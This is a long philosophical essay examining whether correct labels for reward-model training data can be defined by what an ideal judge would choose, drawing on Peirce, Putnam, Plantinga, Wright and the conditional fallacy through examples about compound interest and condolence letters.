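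At other times he called it a hope. Liszka (2019), in *Peirce's convergence theory of truth redux*, reports that in 1893 Peirce revised his 1878 essay, changing a "great law" of convergence to a "great hope". Legg explains that it makes little sense to inquire into a question unless you suppose that it has an answer, and that people who suppose so are more likely to find one. Peirce was careful not to treat the need for an answer as evidence that there is one. He remarked that it might be indispensable for him to have $500 in the bank, because he had written cheques for that amount, but that this had never affected his balance. He compared the inquirer to a whist player with three cards left who can win only if the other cards lie in a certain way. She should play as if they do, though she has no reason to believe it.

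Much of the disagreement eases if we separate what truth is from whether a particular question has a true answer. Peirce did this in a 1908 letter. He did not claim to be certain that sufficient inquiry would lead to any belief, but said of such a belief "that alone is what I call Truth". He can therefore define truth by the final opinion and only hope, for each question he takes up, that inquiry would reach one.

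Only the definition is a claim about what makes a label correct. If we merely expect or hope that opinion will converge on the correct labels, something else makes them correct. A team that asks which condolence draft is better may still reasonably proceed in the hope that there is an answer. But needing a gold label does not create one, just as writing cheques did not put money in Peirce's account.

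### Does reality cause the final opinion?

"The Fixation of Belief" says that careful inquirers end up with the same beliefs because real things act on everyone's senses. "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" says that the real is whatever the final opinion represents, which seems to explain reality in terms of agreement. It is hard to accept both, because if being real is just being represented in the final opinion, then saying that inquirers agree because a thing is real seems to mean that they agree because they agree.

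In *Constitution, Causation, and the Final Opinion*, Klemick argues that Peirce held both views and reconciled them by adopting a very thin notion of cause. In an 1871 review, Peirce thought that we add nothing when we say that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "soporific power", since ascribing a power to a thing only means that certain events regularly follow. His 1872 drafts treat gravity the same way. Gravity causes an inkstand to fall, yet it is only the fact that the inkstand and other objects will fall. Real things can cause the final opinion in the same sense, even though they are nothing more than the fact that inquirers will come to agree about them.

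Hookway and others avoid the conflict by denying that Peirce thought the final opinion constitutes reality. On their reading, convergence in inquiry reveals what is real. Klemick has the stronger case about the early texts, because in the drafts Peirce calls the view that the final opinion constitutes reality an "Idealistic theory" and rejects the idea that real things are a further fact behind the agreement.

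However, the thin notion of cause is too weak for an account of correct labels. People who check the sum agree on £1,629 because each year's interest earns interest in later years. If "they agree because answer A is right" only restates that they would agree, we lose this explanation. Peirce was writing about physical objects, so a defender could exempt arithmetic, but then the final opinion is not what makes A correct. Hookway's reading keeps the explanation, but it makes the final opinion only very good evidence that A is correct.

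### Facts that nobody can recover

Peirce raised the problem of forgotten details of history, the lost books of the ancients and buried secrets. Legg collects examples that later philosophers added, such as the number of dinosaurs that ever lived and the number of cakes on a tray at a party years ago. Suppose nobody counted the cakes and everyone has forgotten them. No future inquiry seems likely to reveal the number, so the definition implies that no answer is true, even though there was surely some number of cakes on the tray.

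Peirce replied that it is "unphilosophical" to suppose of any given question that investigation would never answer it. He pointed out that a few years earlier, nobody would have said we could find out what the stars are made of. The philosopher Auguste Comte had chosen the chemistry of the stars as his example of something unknowable, shortly before the invention of the spectroscope.

This is a good reason not to declare any particular fact lost for good. But Klemick points out that the definition requires the stronger claim that sufficient inquiry would recover every such fact, and nothing in the history of science supports that. Legg considers a related case, in which someone proposes entities that we could never detect even in principle, and replies that Peirce can call the proposal meaningless because it gives us nothing to expect. This reply does not help with the cakes, because any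 guest could have counted them.

The later wording gives Peirce a better reply. If a guest had counted the cakes at the time, she would have got a number that others could have confirmed. The final opinion then includes what people would have concluded had they looked while the evidence was still there. This reply probably works for the cakes, but Alvin Plantinga objects that bringing about the conditions for an inquiry may change the facts. For example, the guest who counts the cakes may also eat one. The alternative is to follow Hookway, who accepts that some facts are lost and gives up the definition.

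Lost facts are common in labelling projects. InstructGPT's contractors had to judge users' intentions without being able to ask them. Suppose a user typed an ambiguous request and has since forgotten what she meant. A panel could study her words for years and would at best converge on what most people mean by them. If she meant something else, the panel's settled opinion is wrong. Asking her at the time would have given the right answer, so the relevant inquiry was possible only before the labelling began.

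### Truths that nobody ever knows

An argument that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963 raises a problem even where no evidence has disappeared. Suppose the tray held twelve cakes and nobody ever finds out. Then it is true that "the tray held twelve cakes, and nobody ever knows that it did." But nobody could know this whole statement, because anyone who did would know that there were twelve cakes, which would make the second half false. So if there is a truth that nobody ever knows, there is also a truth that nobody could know. This means that if every truth is knowable, each truth is known by someone at some time, which is absurd.

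The argument applies to Peirce's definition with little change. Successful inquiry into the statement would reveal the number of cakes and so make the statement false. Inquirers would therefore never settle on it, even though it is true as things stand.

A defender could restrict the definition to statements whose truth does not depend on whether anyone inquires into them. Most labels would pass this test. For example, £1,629 is the right figure whether or not anybody checks. But a defender who does this concedes that truth in general is not the same as the final opinion. The hope that inquiry will settle a question is less open to objection than the definition, because Peirce thought that inquirers need to hope for an answer only to the question in front of them. He called it an unjustified leap to conclude that every question has one.

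### More raters, same mistake

Liszka thinks Peirce had more than a hope that inquiry would converge on the truth, because convergence follows from the law of large numbers. This theorem implies that as you draw more fair samples from a population, their average approaches the true proportion in the population. Peirce held that all reasoning that goes beyond its premises infers the character of a whole from a sample. In 1902 he claimed he could show that induction, if done properly and for long enough, cannot ultimately lead to a false conclusion. Liszka concludes that convergence on the truth is mathematically proven to be possible, and that many inquiries have already achieved it.

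The interest example raises a problem for this reading. Suppose 60% of a large pool of raters prefer answer B. A random group of five will produce a majority for B about 68% of the time, a group of 101 about 98% of the time, and a group of 1,001 almost always. The theorem holds, but the truth that the sample approaches is that 60% of the pool prefers B. Someone who used the majority answer to find out what £1,000 becomes would grow steadily more confident in the wrong figure as they added raters.

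In 1900, Peirce gave the example of someone who estimates that a fire is three miles away. To test the estimate, he says, they could break into the Houses of Parliament, take the standard yard, lay it end to end all the way to the fire and count. The count should be near 5,280, and the results of many repetitions should cluster around one number. If they instead used a stick that was 1% too short, the counts would cluster just as tightly, but around 5,333, and repeating the measurement would never reveal the error. Similarly, recruiting more raters who share a mistake will not reveal the mistake.

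Liszka can reply that inquirers test hypotheses rather than sample opinions. He describes what Peirce called qualitative induction, in which an inquirer deduces as many predictions as she can from a hypothesis and tests them. If answer B used the right method, £1,000 would become £1,100 after two years. The correct figure is £1,102.50, so a single check refutes B however many raters prefer it.

The reply successfully defends Peirce's method, but the law of large numbers contributes very little to that defence. The law relates a sample to the population it came from, but doesn't determine which population is relevant to the question. It is also hard to apply to predictions. Legg notes that Peirce himself denied that predictions are units, since they may be more or less detailed, so it is unclear what would count as the proportion of a hypothesis's predictions that come true. The certainty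 the law gives to estimates of a proportion from fair samples doesn't extend to the testing of hypotheses in general.

The convergence of inquiry is distinctive because its methods can expose one another's errors. The astronomers and laboratory scientists who measured light used different methods, so they were unlikely to share a mistake. Similarly, one person could work out the interest year by year, another could use the formula and a third could look at a real account. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence than that of a thousand raters who went by the confident tone of answer B. Peirce wrote that even if he persuaded himself and every witness that the inkstand on his table was an illusion, a camera, a balance and new witnesses would eventually force them to recognise that it was real.

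Whether inquiry would settle on one of the condolence drafts depends on the question. If raters are judging which draft the colleague would rather receive, they could find out how close she was to her father, or someone could ask her. If they are judging which draft is simply better, it is much less clear what could settle the question as the camera or the balance could. More raters would give a more precise estimate of how the pool divides. Discussion might lead them to agree, but perhaps only until tastes changed. If opinion would keep changing however long people discussed the drafts, Peirce's definition implies that neither draft is the correct choice.

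## Putnam: justification under good enough conditions

Peirce defined truth by what people would believe if they could inquire for as long as they needed. The Harvard philosopher Hilary Putnam (1926–2016) also tied truth to what people could justify believing, but he required only conditions good enough for the statement in question. Applied to labels, his account needs a less idealised judge, perhaps an ordinary rater with enough time and the right information.

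### Truth as idealised rational acceptability

A belief is rationally acceptable to someone who has good grounds for it. Truth must involve more than this, because people's grounds change. Sankey, in *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect*, recounts Putnam's example of the sentence "The Earth is flat". People may once have had good grounds for believing it, but it can't have been true then and false now unless the Earth has changed shape. Medina (1996), in *What is «true» in internal realism?*, explains Putnam's further point that justification comes in degrees and belongs to a particular person at a particular time. A rater without a calculator might have some grounds for trusting the £1,500 answer, while a rater who has done the sum has none.

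Putnam's solution in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) was to treat truth as "an idealization of rational acceptability", in a passage quoted by Wright in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic* (2000). Putnam says we talk as if there were epistemically ideal conditions, and we call a statement true if it would be justified under them. He compares these conditions to the frictionless planes of physics. No real surface is free of friction, but physicists can work out how a block would slide down a frictionless one, and real slopes can come close. Ideal conditions are also out of reach, and Putnam adds that we can't even be certain of having come close enough to them.

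On this view, truth is independent of the justification we have here and now, but not of all possible justification. Putnam also expected truth to be stable, so a true statement should not stop being true when opinion shifts. He called his account an informal elucidation of truth, not a formal definition, so anyone who uses it to define the correct label is going further than he did.

Medina objects to the comparison with friction. Friction means the same thing on every surface and physicists can measure it, so they know what zero friction would be. Justification has no such common scale. Good light helps you see whether there is a chair in a room, but it doesn't help you calculate compound interest. Putnam himself wrote that there is no general rule for determining which conditions are better for justifying an arbitrary empirical judgement.

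### A theory that passes every test

Putnam called this position internal realism and opposed it to metaphysical realism, which he had once held. A metaphysical realist thinks that the world is a fixed collection of objects that exist independently of our minds, and that a statement is true if it corresponds to how those objects are. In his 1976 lecture *Realism and Reason*, Putnam argued that this makes truth "radically non-epistemic", meaning that no amount of evidence could guarantee it. Even if scientists had a simple, consistent and plausible theory that predicted every observation correctly, a metaphysical realist would say that it might still be false, because we might all be brains in vats whose experiences come from a computer.

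Putnam thought this supposition made no sense, and he argued this using a result from logic. Any consistent theory has at least one interpretation, an assignment of its words to things, that makes all its sentences true. If the theory is also ideal, some such interpretation will fit every observation too. So a realist who says the theory is false must explain why this interpretation is wrong. The realist might reply that our words refer to whatever causes us to use them, but Putnam answered that "causes" is another word that needs interpreting.

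Medina replies that this argument, even if it defeats correspondence, does not show that truth depends on justification. On a simpler view, calling a statement true adds nothing to making the statement, so "£1,629 is the right figure" is true if and only if £1,629 is the right figure, with no reference to judges. This seems correct, so Putnam's case against metaphysical realism gives little support to an ideal-judge definition of labels.

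Rejecting metaphysical realism would not make gold labels infallible either. A team that has run every check it can think of may still have a wrong label, and Putnam could agree, because the team's checks fall short of ideal conditions.

### The chair in the study

In the preface to *Realism with a Human Face* (1990), Putnam says he never meant his ideal conditions to be a single situation, a finished science that could settle every question, though many readers took them that way. He also says that we can verify some statements only by failing to verify others. For example, if we established that nobody will ever verify or falsify a certain statement, we could not also find out whether it is true. Labelling has a more ordinary version of this problem. A rater has to come to a message fresh to judge how it strikes someone on first reading, but she may need to read it five times to catch every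 error.

Putnam's example is the statement "There is a chair in my study." To judge it under good conditions, you would look in the study, in daylight or with the lights on, with good eyesight and a clear head. He was willing to drop the word "ideal", which he thought was only a metaphor, and say that some conditions are better than others for judging a particular statement.

Wright expresses the difference in two formulas, known as biconditionals because they use "if and only if". In the Peircean version, U is the limit of inquiry, where people have all the relevant information:

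P is true if and only if people who appraised P under conditions U would believe it.

The Putnamian version replaces U with conditions that depend on the statement:

P is true if and only if people who appraised P under conditions good enough for P would believe it.

In the ideal-judge schema, C can now vary from item to item. The formula is Wright's reconstruction, and he doubts that it fully captures Putnam's 1990 view. Putnam often wrote more vaguely, as when he denied that truth "totally outruns the possibility of justification".

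### Why Putnam gave the view up

Putnam renounced internal realism at a conference at the University of St Andrews in November 1990, according to Dell'Utri's *Putnam's Conception of Truth* (2016). He set out its replacement in his 1994 Dewey Lectures. There he discusses Lizzie Borden, whom a Massachusetts jury acquitted in 1893 of murdering her father and stepmother. It may be true that she killed them with an axe even if nobody can ever establish it. If so, Putnam says, it is true simply because she did it. We can understand this without being able to verify it, just as we understand that some killers are never caught.

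Wright argues that this example didn't require a retraction. The Putnamian formula is about what people would believe under good conditions, and those conditions may have existed only in the past. Borden herself was well placed to judge, and anyone else in the house at the time of the killings would have been too. The same reply works for the user who has forgotten what she meant by an ambiguous request, since she was well placed to judge when she typed it.

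Putnam's other example, "There are no intelligent extraterrestrials", is harder to answer. Wright suggests that people who knew enough about how life begins and how matter is distributed in the universe could reach a justified opinion, but it would rest on probabilities. If the odds were heavily against life elsewhere, well-placed judges might justifiably believe that we are alone when, by luck, we are not. It seems reasonable to allow for this possibility, and Wright accepts that anyone who does has to give up the link between truth and justification under good conditions, even in the revised version he designed to avoid certain formal objections.

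Putnam later replaced internal realism with the view that truth amounts to different things in different areas. As Dell'Utri explains, calling a statement true still means calling it correct, but what counts as correct depends on whether the statement is about mathematics, ethics or everyday objects. Putnam continued to hold that different statements need different standards, but he no longer explained truth in general through justification. A labelling team could agree with this later view and still ask which conditions are good for judging each item. It would treat a verdict reached under those conditions as evidence that a label is correct, not as what makes it correct.

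### Good conditions for the interest example

For the question about £1,000 at 5% compound interest, the list of good conditions is short:

- ten minutes without interruption
- a working calculator
- the knowledge that each year's interest is added to the balance before the next year's interest is worked out, or the formula that follows from this
- an instruction to choose the accurate answer, whichever one reads better

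A rater in these conditions would almost certainly choose answer A. The list doesn't include £1,629, and someone could write it without knowing the answer. It also gives possible reasons why the three raters preferred £1,500. They may not have had a calculator, or nobody may have told them to check the sum.

Even a careful rater sometimes presses the wrong key. Wright discusses a similar worry about perception, raised by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, and suggests that the formula could require only that people would believe the statement in the overwhelming majority of cases. Suppose that raters in good conditions choose A 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model would then score A above B by the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, or about 2.9. This gives the reward model a finite target, but the size of the gap reflects how often people slip with calculators, not how much better A is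 than B.

### Good conditions for the condolence drafts

The first conditions for the condolence drafts are just as easy to list. A rater should have time to read both drafts twice. The rater should also know how close the colleague and her father were, how well the colleague knows the user, and what people in their community usually write after a death. A team can check that these conditions hold without deciding which draft is better.

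Raters may still disagree even if we add the natural requirement that they have been bereaved themselves. One who lost a parent last month may prefer the warm draft because it acknowledges what she is feeling, while one who lost a parent ten years ago may remember being worn out by long letters and prefer the plain one. To say which of them is better placed to judge, we would have to know whether fresh grief improves or distorts people's judgement of such letters. It is hard to see how we could find that out without already knowing which letters are better.

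The same problem arises if we require the rater to be sympathetic, but not enough to cloud her judgement, since clouded judgement is judgement that tends to go wrong. If we require tact, we are asking for someone good at finding the right words, which is very close to asking for someone who would choose the better draft.

Putnam wrote that we can't say which conditions are good for judging moral questions without using moral language, and he didn't regard this as a defect. After all, we can't describe good conditions for seeing a chair without mentioning ordinary things like rooms and lights. But you can tell that the light is on without deciding whether there is a chair in the room, whereas to tell whether a rater is tactful, you have to look at what she says in delicate situations and decide whether she chose well.

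The list of good conditions is easier to complete if the team asks a narrower question, such as which draft the colleague would rather receive. The conditions might then be that she reads both drafts in private and doesn't need to spare the user's feelings. The team would still have to specify when she reads them, because she might prefer the plain draft in the week of the funeral and the warm one a month later. But it could choose the day the user plans to send the message, without judging which draft is better.

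Even for the broader question, the unfinished list is enough to identify some mistakes. A rater who thought that the colleague had lost a distant uncle was in worse conditions than one who read the request properly, so the team has a reason to discount her label. But suppose that five raters meet every condition that anyone can agree on and still split three to two. Well-placed people in general would then not believe that the plain draft is better, nor that the warm one is, so neither claim is true on the most natural reading of the Putnamian formula. Wright, following the philosopher Michael Dummett, points out that anyone who ties truth to what people could know loses the guarantee that every statement is either true or false. A defender of the formula can therefore accept that this pair has no correct label, even though a dataset that forces raters to choose will still record a label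 for it.

### Can anyone name the conditions first?

Putnam's version is more practical than Peirce's because a team can't carry out endless inquiry, but it can write down what a rater needs for a particular kind of item and check whether she had it. It can also use different conditions for different items, much as RewardBench 2 tests a rule about the letter u with a program but has researchers verify its mathematics answers. Putnam's version does no better than Peirce's later wording on facts that nobody can now recover, since both can appeal to what someone would have found at the time.

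Peirce's version handles mistakes about method better, because inquirers who go on long enough can discover that their standards were poor. Medina objects that if truth is justification under conditions we now consider ideal, it will change whenever our standards do, which is the instability Putnam wanted to avoid. Wright would answer that the list can grow, since science may reveal sources of error that nobody had thought of. For example, if a team learned that confident wording misleads raters, it could have someone rewrite both answers in the same flat style before raters compare them.

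The list can be left open only up to a point. Wright observes that if "good enough" just means whatever it takes to get the right answer, even the most extreme realist could accept the formula, and it would not explain what makes an answer right. The formula is informative only if we can describe the conditions in some other way.

In the interest example, we can tell that a calculator would help without knowing that the answer is £1,629. But we trust calculators partly because they give the right results for sums that we can check by hand, so even here we rely on knowing some correct answers. A team could use such sums to test its raters before giving them new ones. To test raters' tact in the same way, it would need a set of condolence letters that somebody had already ranked correctly.

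## Why ideal-condition definitions threaten to be circular

Anyone who defines the correct label as the one a judge would give in ideal conditions has to describe those conditions, and both ways of doing so have a problem. If you describe them as whatever a judge needs to get the label right, the definition is circular, because the correct label becomes the one a judge would give if she were certain to give the correct label. You can avoid this by describing the conditions independently, for example as ten quiet minutes and a calculator, but then nothing guarantees that the judge will be right.

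Ben-Moshe says in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that the conditions for moral judgement have to guarantee that the judges' responses are authoritative, but that we can't define those conditions as the ones in which people get the right results, "on pain of circularity".

### Two lists for one sum

Wright answers that the description of ideal conditions must be constructive. It may build on our ordinary idea of what it takes to judge a statement well, but it may not appeal, openly or implicitly, to whatever it takes to be right. He proposes that some such list of conditions exists for each statement, and that this is part of the concept of truth, but he doesn't require anyone to have a finished list for every statement.

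The earlier list of good conditions for the interest example seems to pass this test. It includes an instruction to choose the accurate answer, but "accurate" only specifies which question the rater should answer, without assuming that she will answer it correctly.

A second list could replace the rule for compound interest with the rule that the bank pays 5% of the original £1,000 each year. This list is just as constructive, and raters who follow it will choose £1,500. We reject it because it describes simple interest and the user asked about compound interest. So we use the meaning of "compound" to choose between the lists. But that meaning, together with arithmetic, already makes £1,629 the answer. Raters with the first list are reliable because their conditions include the rule that determines the answer. Their verdict adds nothing to that rule, and they may make a mistake in applying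 it.

A constructive list can therefore describe good judges of the sum without describing what makes a label correct. A defender of the constitutive claim might reply that looking for a guarantee is a mistake, because if the verdict makes the label correct, judges have no separate fact to miss, just as a club's members choose their treasurer rather than discover who it is. This reply fails for compound interest. It is more promising for the condolence drafts, but the defender would still have to answer a question pressed by the philosopher David Enoch, which is why we should idealise the judges at all if they aren't tracking anything.

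### Plantinga's argument

Even a perfect list of conditions would not help if the "if and only if" statement were false. Alvin Plantinga argued in a 1982 address, *How to Be an Anti-Realist*, that a definition of truth by ideal conditions has an absurd consequence. Wright gives a simplified and more general version. Let Q be the statement that conditions are ideal. The theory under attack is that, for every statement P:

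P is true if and only if, were Q to hold, judges would believe P.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. The theory is about what truth is, so if it holds at all, it holds in every possible situation.
2. Suppose, to see whether it can be so, that in some possible situation Q holds but the judges don't believe Q.
3. In that situation Q is true. But it isn't the case there that judges would believe Q if Q held, because Q does hold and they don't believe it.
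4. The theory covers every statement, so we can put Q in place of P. Q is then true exactly when judges would believe Q if Q held. Step 3 contradicts this, so the situation in step 2 is impossible.
5. Necessarily, then, if Q holds, judges believe Q.
6. It follows that if Q were to hold, judges would believe Q.
7. This is the right-hand side of the theory with Q in place of P. So the left-hand side is also true, which means that Q is true.
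8. Conditions are therefore already ideal.

Nobody had to examine any actual judges to reach the conclusion that conditions are ideal. Defenders of the theory think that conditions are not ideal, which is why they wrote "would believe".

Plantinga's conclusion was stronger. *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy* (Brogaard and Salerno, 2005) sets out his reasoning in thirteen steps, which add the principle that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary. With this principle, the argument concludes that conditions are ideal in every possible situation, so every possible situation contains a judge. Because human beings might never have existed, Plantinga concluded that the sensible way to tie truth to minds is to believe in God. In his closing words, quoted by the philosophy blogger exapologist (2009), he endorses the intuition that truth is not independent of mind and explains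 it by God's beliefs. Wright ignores this extra step because he thinks the weaker conclusion is bad enough.

The same thing can happen in a spreadsheet. Suppose a dataset has a column headed "An ideal judge has reviewed this item", and the team counts an entry as correct if and only if an ideal judge who reviewed the item would make it. An ideal judge who reviewed the interest example would know that she had reviewed it and would enter "yes". The same reasoning applies to every other item, so "yes" is the correct entry for the whole column, even if no ideal judge has ever reviewed any of the items.

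A defender could keep the theory's claim that judges in ideal conditions would believe every true statement and drop its claim that everything they would believe is true. This blocks step 7. But it also allows judges to be wrong in ideal conditions, as Wright points out, so their verdicts can't define what is correct.

Putnam's version, in which each statement has its own good conditions, looks safer. Conditions that are good for judging P may not be good for judging whether those conditions hold, so we can't always make the substitution in step 4. Brogaard and Salerno trace Plantinga's result to an ambiguity between "every statement has some conditions that are ideal for judging it" and the much stronger claim that "some conditions are ideal for judging every statement". His proof needs the stronger claim.

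Wright doubts that Putnam's version always escapes this problem. Someone who is well placed to see whether there is a chair in the study also seems well placed to judge that she is in a well-lit study with good eyesight and a clear head. Brogaard and Salerno give a clearer example: "Conditions are ideal for judging whether some statement is true." Any conditions that are ideal for judging this statement are, trivially, ideal for judging some statement, so they make it true. By the same kind of proof, the statement is true in every possible situation, and every possible world contains someone to do the judging. This rules out a universe without minds, which surely could have existed, although it doesn't establish that anyone is omniscient.

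Moretti, in *Brogaard and Salerno on antirealism and the conditional fallacy*, replies that Brogaard and Salerno's proof presupposes a controversial reading of "would" statements that their opponents need not accept. Brogaard and Salerno had themselves noted that a step like step 6 is open to dispute if the ideal conditions are impossible, because philosophers disagree about what would be true if something impossible happened. A judge who has all the relevant information about everything may well be impossible, but the same absurd result follows from a column headed "A rater has checked this sum for an hour with a calculator", which describes something possible.

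### When the test changes the facts

Plantinga's argument concerns an instance of a more general mistake, which Shope (1978) called the conditional fallacy in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*. People commit it when they define a present fact by what would happen under certain conditions, although the fact could change if those conditions arose. Shope found the fallacy in the work of several prominent philosophers, including Roderick Firth's writings on knowledge and John Rawls's definition of "good".

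In *Dispositions and modals*, Anthony retells an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A sorcerer is so fond of a fragile glass that if anyone struck it, she would instantly make it as durable as steel. The glass is fragile, but it wouldn't break if struck, so "fragile" can't simply mean "would break if struck".

Labels can have the same problem as the sorcerer's glass. Take the label "This answer would mislead most raters", applied to answer B, which gives £1,500. Answer B misled three of the five raters. Suppose it would mislead most other raters too, so the label is correct. Now imagine that all raters are ideal, with full information and plenty of time. Answer B would mislead none of them, so they would say the label was incorrect, and they would be right about their own situation. But if we define the correct label for our situation by what they would say in theirs, we have to conclude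 that answer B isn't misleading.

This case depends on how many people we idealise. If we imagine one ideal judge among ordinary raters, she can still see that answer B would mislead most of them. But adding even one ideal judge can change whether other labels are true. Suppose the two raters who chose answer A merely liked its layout, so "No rater has spotted the error in answer B" is true. An ideal rater who looked at answer B would spot the error and make this label false. Wright treats Fitch's argument about truths that nobody ever knows as a special case of the same problem.

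He also says that such a definition can hold as a matter of meaning only if we know in advance that creating the good conditions would not change whether the statement is true. We know this about the accuracy of £1,629, because giving someone a calculator doesn't affect compound interest, but we don't know it about every label for the condolence drafts. For example, if the question is which draft would comfort the colleague more, and good conditions require her to be calm, then making her calm may remove the grief that made the warm draft comforting.

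One possible repair is to define the label by a disposition. The sorcerer's glass remains disposed to break, whatever the sorcerer would do. *Response-dependence and Conditional Fallacy Problems* considers Mark Johnston's proposal to state such definitions explicitly in terms of dispositions. This may help with "misleading", because answer B's confident wording could dispose it to mislead ordinary readers even if no such readers existed. It helps less with "No rater has spotted the error", which describes what has happened to the answer, not a disposition of the answer.

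### Judging from outside

A different repair keeps the ideal judge but changes what she assesses. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for you is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of you would want the actual you to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton asks what an informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, which is clear fluids, rather than what the informed Lonnie would choose to drink himself.

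We can revise the ideal-judge schema in the same way:

A label L is correct for an item x, as things actually are, if and only if J, in conditions C, would give L to x as things actually are.

The ideal raters now see that answer B misled three of the five actual raters, and call it misleading. An ideal judge who has spotted an error can still report that no actual rater has spotted it. She can also report that no ideal judge has reviewed the item. A calm version of the colleague can recommend the warm draft for her grieving self. Plantinga's argument no longer works, because a judge in ideal conditions would not believe that *our* conditions are ideal.

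A judge in an imaginary situation has to know about our actual one. We could give her a file that records who the raters were, what they read and how long they took. If the file leaves out something relevant, her verdict may be wrong. If we require it to contain everything she needs to get the label right, our definition of a correct label is circular, because it already relies on the idea of getting the label right. For "This answer would mislead most raters", we can probably describe an adequate file without mentioning the correct label, perhaps as the choices and reasons of a large sample of ordinary raters. A general theory of truth would need a file that was adequate for every truth, and it is hard to see how anyone could describe that except as a file that contained all the truths.

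This repair also makes the constitutive claim less plausible for some labels. When the outside judge says that answer B would mislead most raters, she is right because of how ordinary raters respond to it, and they would respond that way even if she had never existed.

### Wright's provisional biconditional

Wright prefers to change the form of the definition. He compares it with an ordinary idea about omniscience, which even people who think that truth has nothing to do with judges would accept:

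A statement is true if and only if an omniscient being, if there were one, would believe it.

This sounds harmless, but if we put "There is an omniscient being" in place of "a statement", Plantinga's reasoning proves that there is one. Wright concludes that the sentence misstates the idea. An omniscient being would believe everything that *would be* true if such a being existed, which may differ from what is true now. He thinks that Peirce's followers made the same mistake and should correct it in the same way. For labels, the corrected statement, which Wright calls a provisional biconditional, is:

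If J were to judge x in conditions C, then L would be correct for x if and only if J gave L to x.

The label "No rater has spotted the error" no longer causes a problem. If an ideal rater judged answer B, she would spot the error, so the label would be incorrect and she wouldn't give it. The two sides therefore agree. In the spreadsheet, if an ideal judge reviewed the item, "yes" would be the correct entry and she would enter it. This doesn't tell us which entry is correct for items she hasn't reviewed.

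But that also makes a provisional biconditional weak as a definition, because it doesn't determine which label is correct when the good conditions don't hold. Wright notes that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap made a similar move in the 1930s when he tried to define words like "soluble". Carnap's first attempt, as Anthony explains, was that a thing is soluble if and only if it dissolves if placed in water. In the logic he was using, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so everything that had never been in water counted as soluble, including Anthony's computer. Carnap then settled for a weaker statement: if you place a thing in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This leaves "soluble" undefined for anything never placed in water.

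Wright's "would" goes somewhat further than Carnap's "if". It links the label an unexamined item would have in good conditions to the verdict a judge would give in those conditions. But it still doesn't determine whether the label is correct now, and most labels come from raters working in conditions that are not ideal. Wright accepts that a provisional biconditional is not an analysis of truth. He offers it as a constraint on truth, which is a more modest aim than defining the correct label.

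To apply the provisional statement to the labels in an actual dataset, we must also assume that putting the judge in good conditions would not change which label is correct. This is obviously true for the interest example, but we know it because we know how compound interest works, which doesn't depend on anybody's verdict. The assumption therefore relies on another account of what makes £1,629 correct.

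The premise may be false for the condolence drafts. Suppose the label records which draft the colleague would rather receive, and good conditions include her reading both in private. Once she knows that the user wrote two versions and had people compare them, she may not want either. To tell whether reading them changed her preference, we would have to know what she preferred beforehand, which the provisional statement leaves undefined.

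In a few cases even the provisional statement fails, because giving the verdict changes the fact being judged. For example, the label "No well-placed judge has labelled this item" is correct until a well-placed judge applies it, and incorrect from then on. Such labels are rare, and a team can easily exclude them once it notices them.

### Tracking the right label or making it right

Even if someone found conditions in which a label is correct if and only if a judge would give it, it would still be unclear why the two go together. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Socrates and Euthyphro both accept that an action is pious if and only if the gods love it, but disagree about which side determines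 the other. Wright named this kind of disagreement the Euthyphro contrast. Vogt notes that in contemporary terms the puzzle may seem to be whether value depends on attitudes or is independent of them.

If a label is right independently of what judges say, we can safely define good judging conditions as whatever it takes to get the label right. Similarly, we can define a good thermometer as one that gives the right temperature, because the room's temperature doesn't depend on the thermometer. But if the judges' verdict makes the label right, this definition is circular, because it relies on the meaning of "right", which their verdict is supposed to determine. The circularity is therefore a problem for the claim that an ideal judge's verdict makes a label right, but not for the claim that the verdict is excellent evidence of the right label.

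One way to test whether the judges' verdict determines the correct label, or the other way round, is to change the judges and keep everything else the same. If all the judges came to approve answer B, they would still be wrong about compound interest, so in this case their verdict doesn't make the label right.

The condolence drafts seem different. If people in the colleague's community gradually came to find long letters of sympathy intrusive, well-placed judges there would begin to prefer the plain draft. It would be odd to say that they had started making mistakes, because the plain draft would have become the better one to send.

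This case may not support the constitutive claim, though it seems to. The plain draft has become better because long letters now make bereaved people uncomfortable, and the judges prefer it because they know this. The recipients' reactions, which are not judgements of the drafts, determine which draft is better, and the judges are tracking those reactions. To support the constitutive claim, we would need a case in which the correct label changed with the judges' verdicts while everything else relevant stayed the same. Perhaps some judgements of literary style are like this, though a critic might say that she too is responding to something in the writing.

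### A definition of labels or a theory of truth

Plantinga's argument and Brogaard and Salerno's version of it both work because a theory of truth has to cover every statement, including statements about judges and their conditions. A team defining "more accurate" or "better draft" can limit its definition to those labels and use its own records to find out whether anyone has reviewed an item. The argument therefore defeats at least the simple form of a general theory that defines truth by ideal conditions, but it doesn't apply to a definition restricted to labels like these.

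The conditional fallacy affects some labelling projects, because many useful labels are about people's reactions. A team that wants its chatbot to stop misleading people needs to know which answers mislead ordinary users. It would get the wrong labels if it defined "misleading" by how an answer would strike fully informed readers. The same is true of "confusing for beginners" and "easy to misread". The outside judge can apply these labels correctly only if she has good information about how ordinary readers respond.

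A definition restricted to labels still faces the whatever-it-takes dilemma, because even a definition of a single label is circular if its conditions include getting that label right. But a restricted definition can rely on facts that it doesn't define. A team that defines "better draft" can require the judge to know how close the colleague was to her father, and can treat that closeness as a fact that doesn't depend on judges. A general theory of truth can't rely on facts in this way, because it must explain what makes each of them true.

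## Who judges the judge: three regress arguments

If the correct label is the one an ideal judge would give, "who judges the judge?" could be any of three questions: what makes it true that she would give that label (the content regress), how anyone could check that she is a good judge (the certification regress), or how she knows what her instructions require (the rule regress). Each answer seems to raise the same question again, without end.

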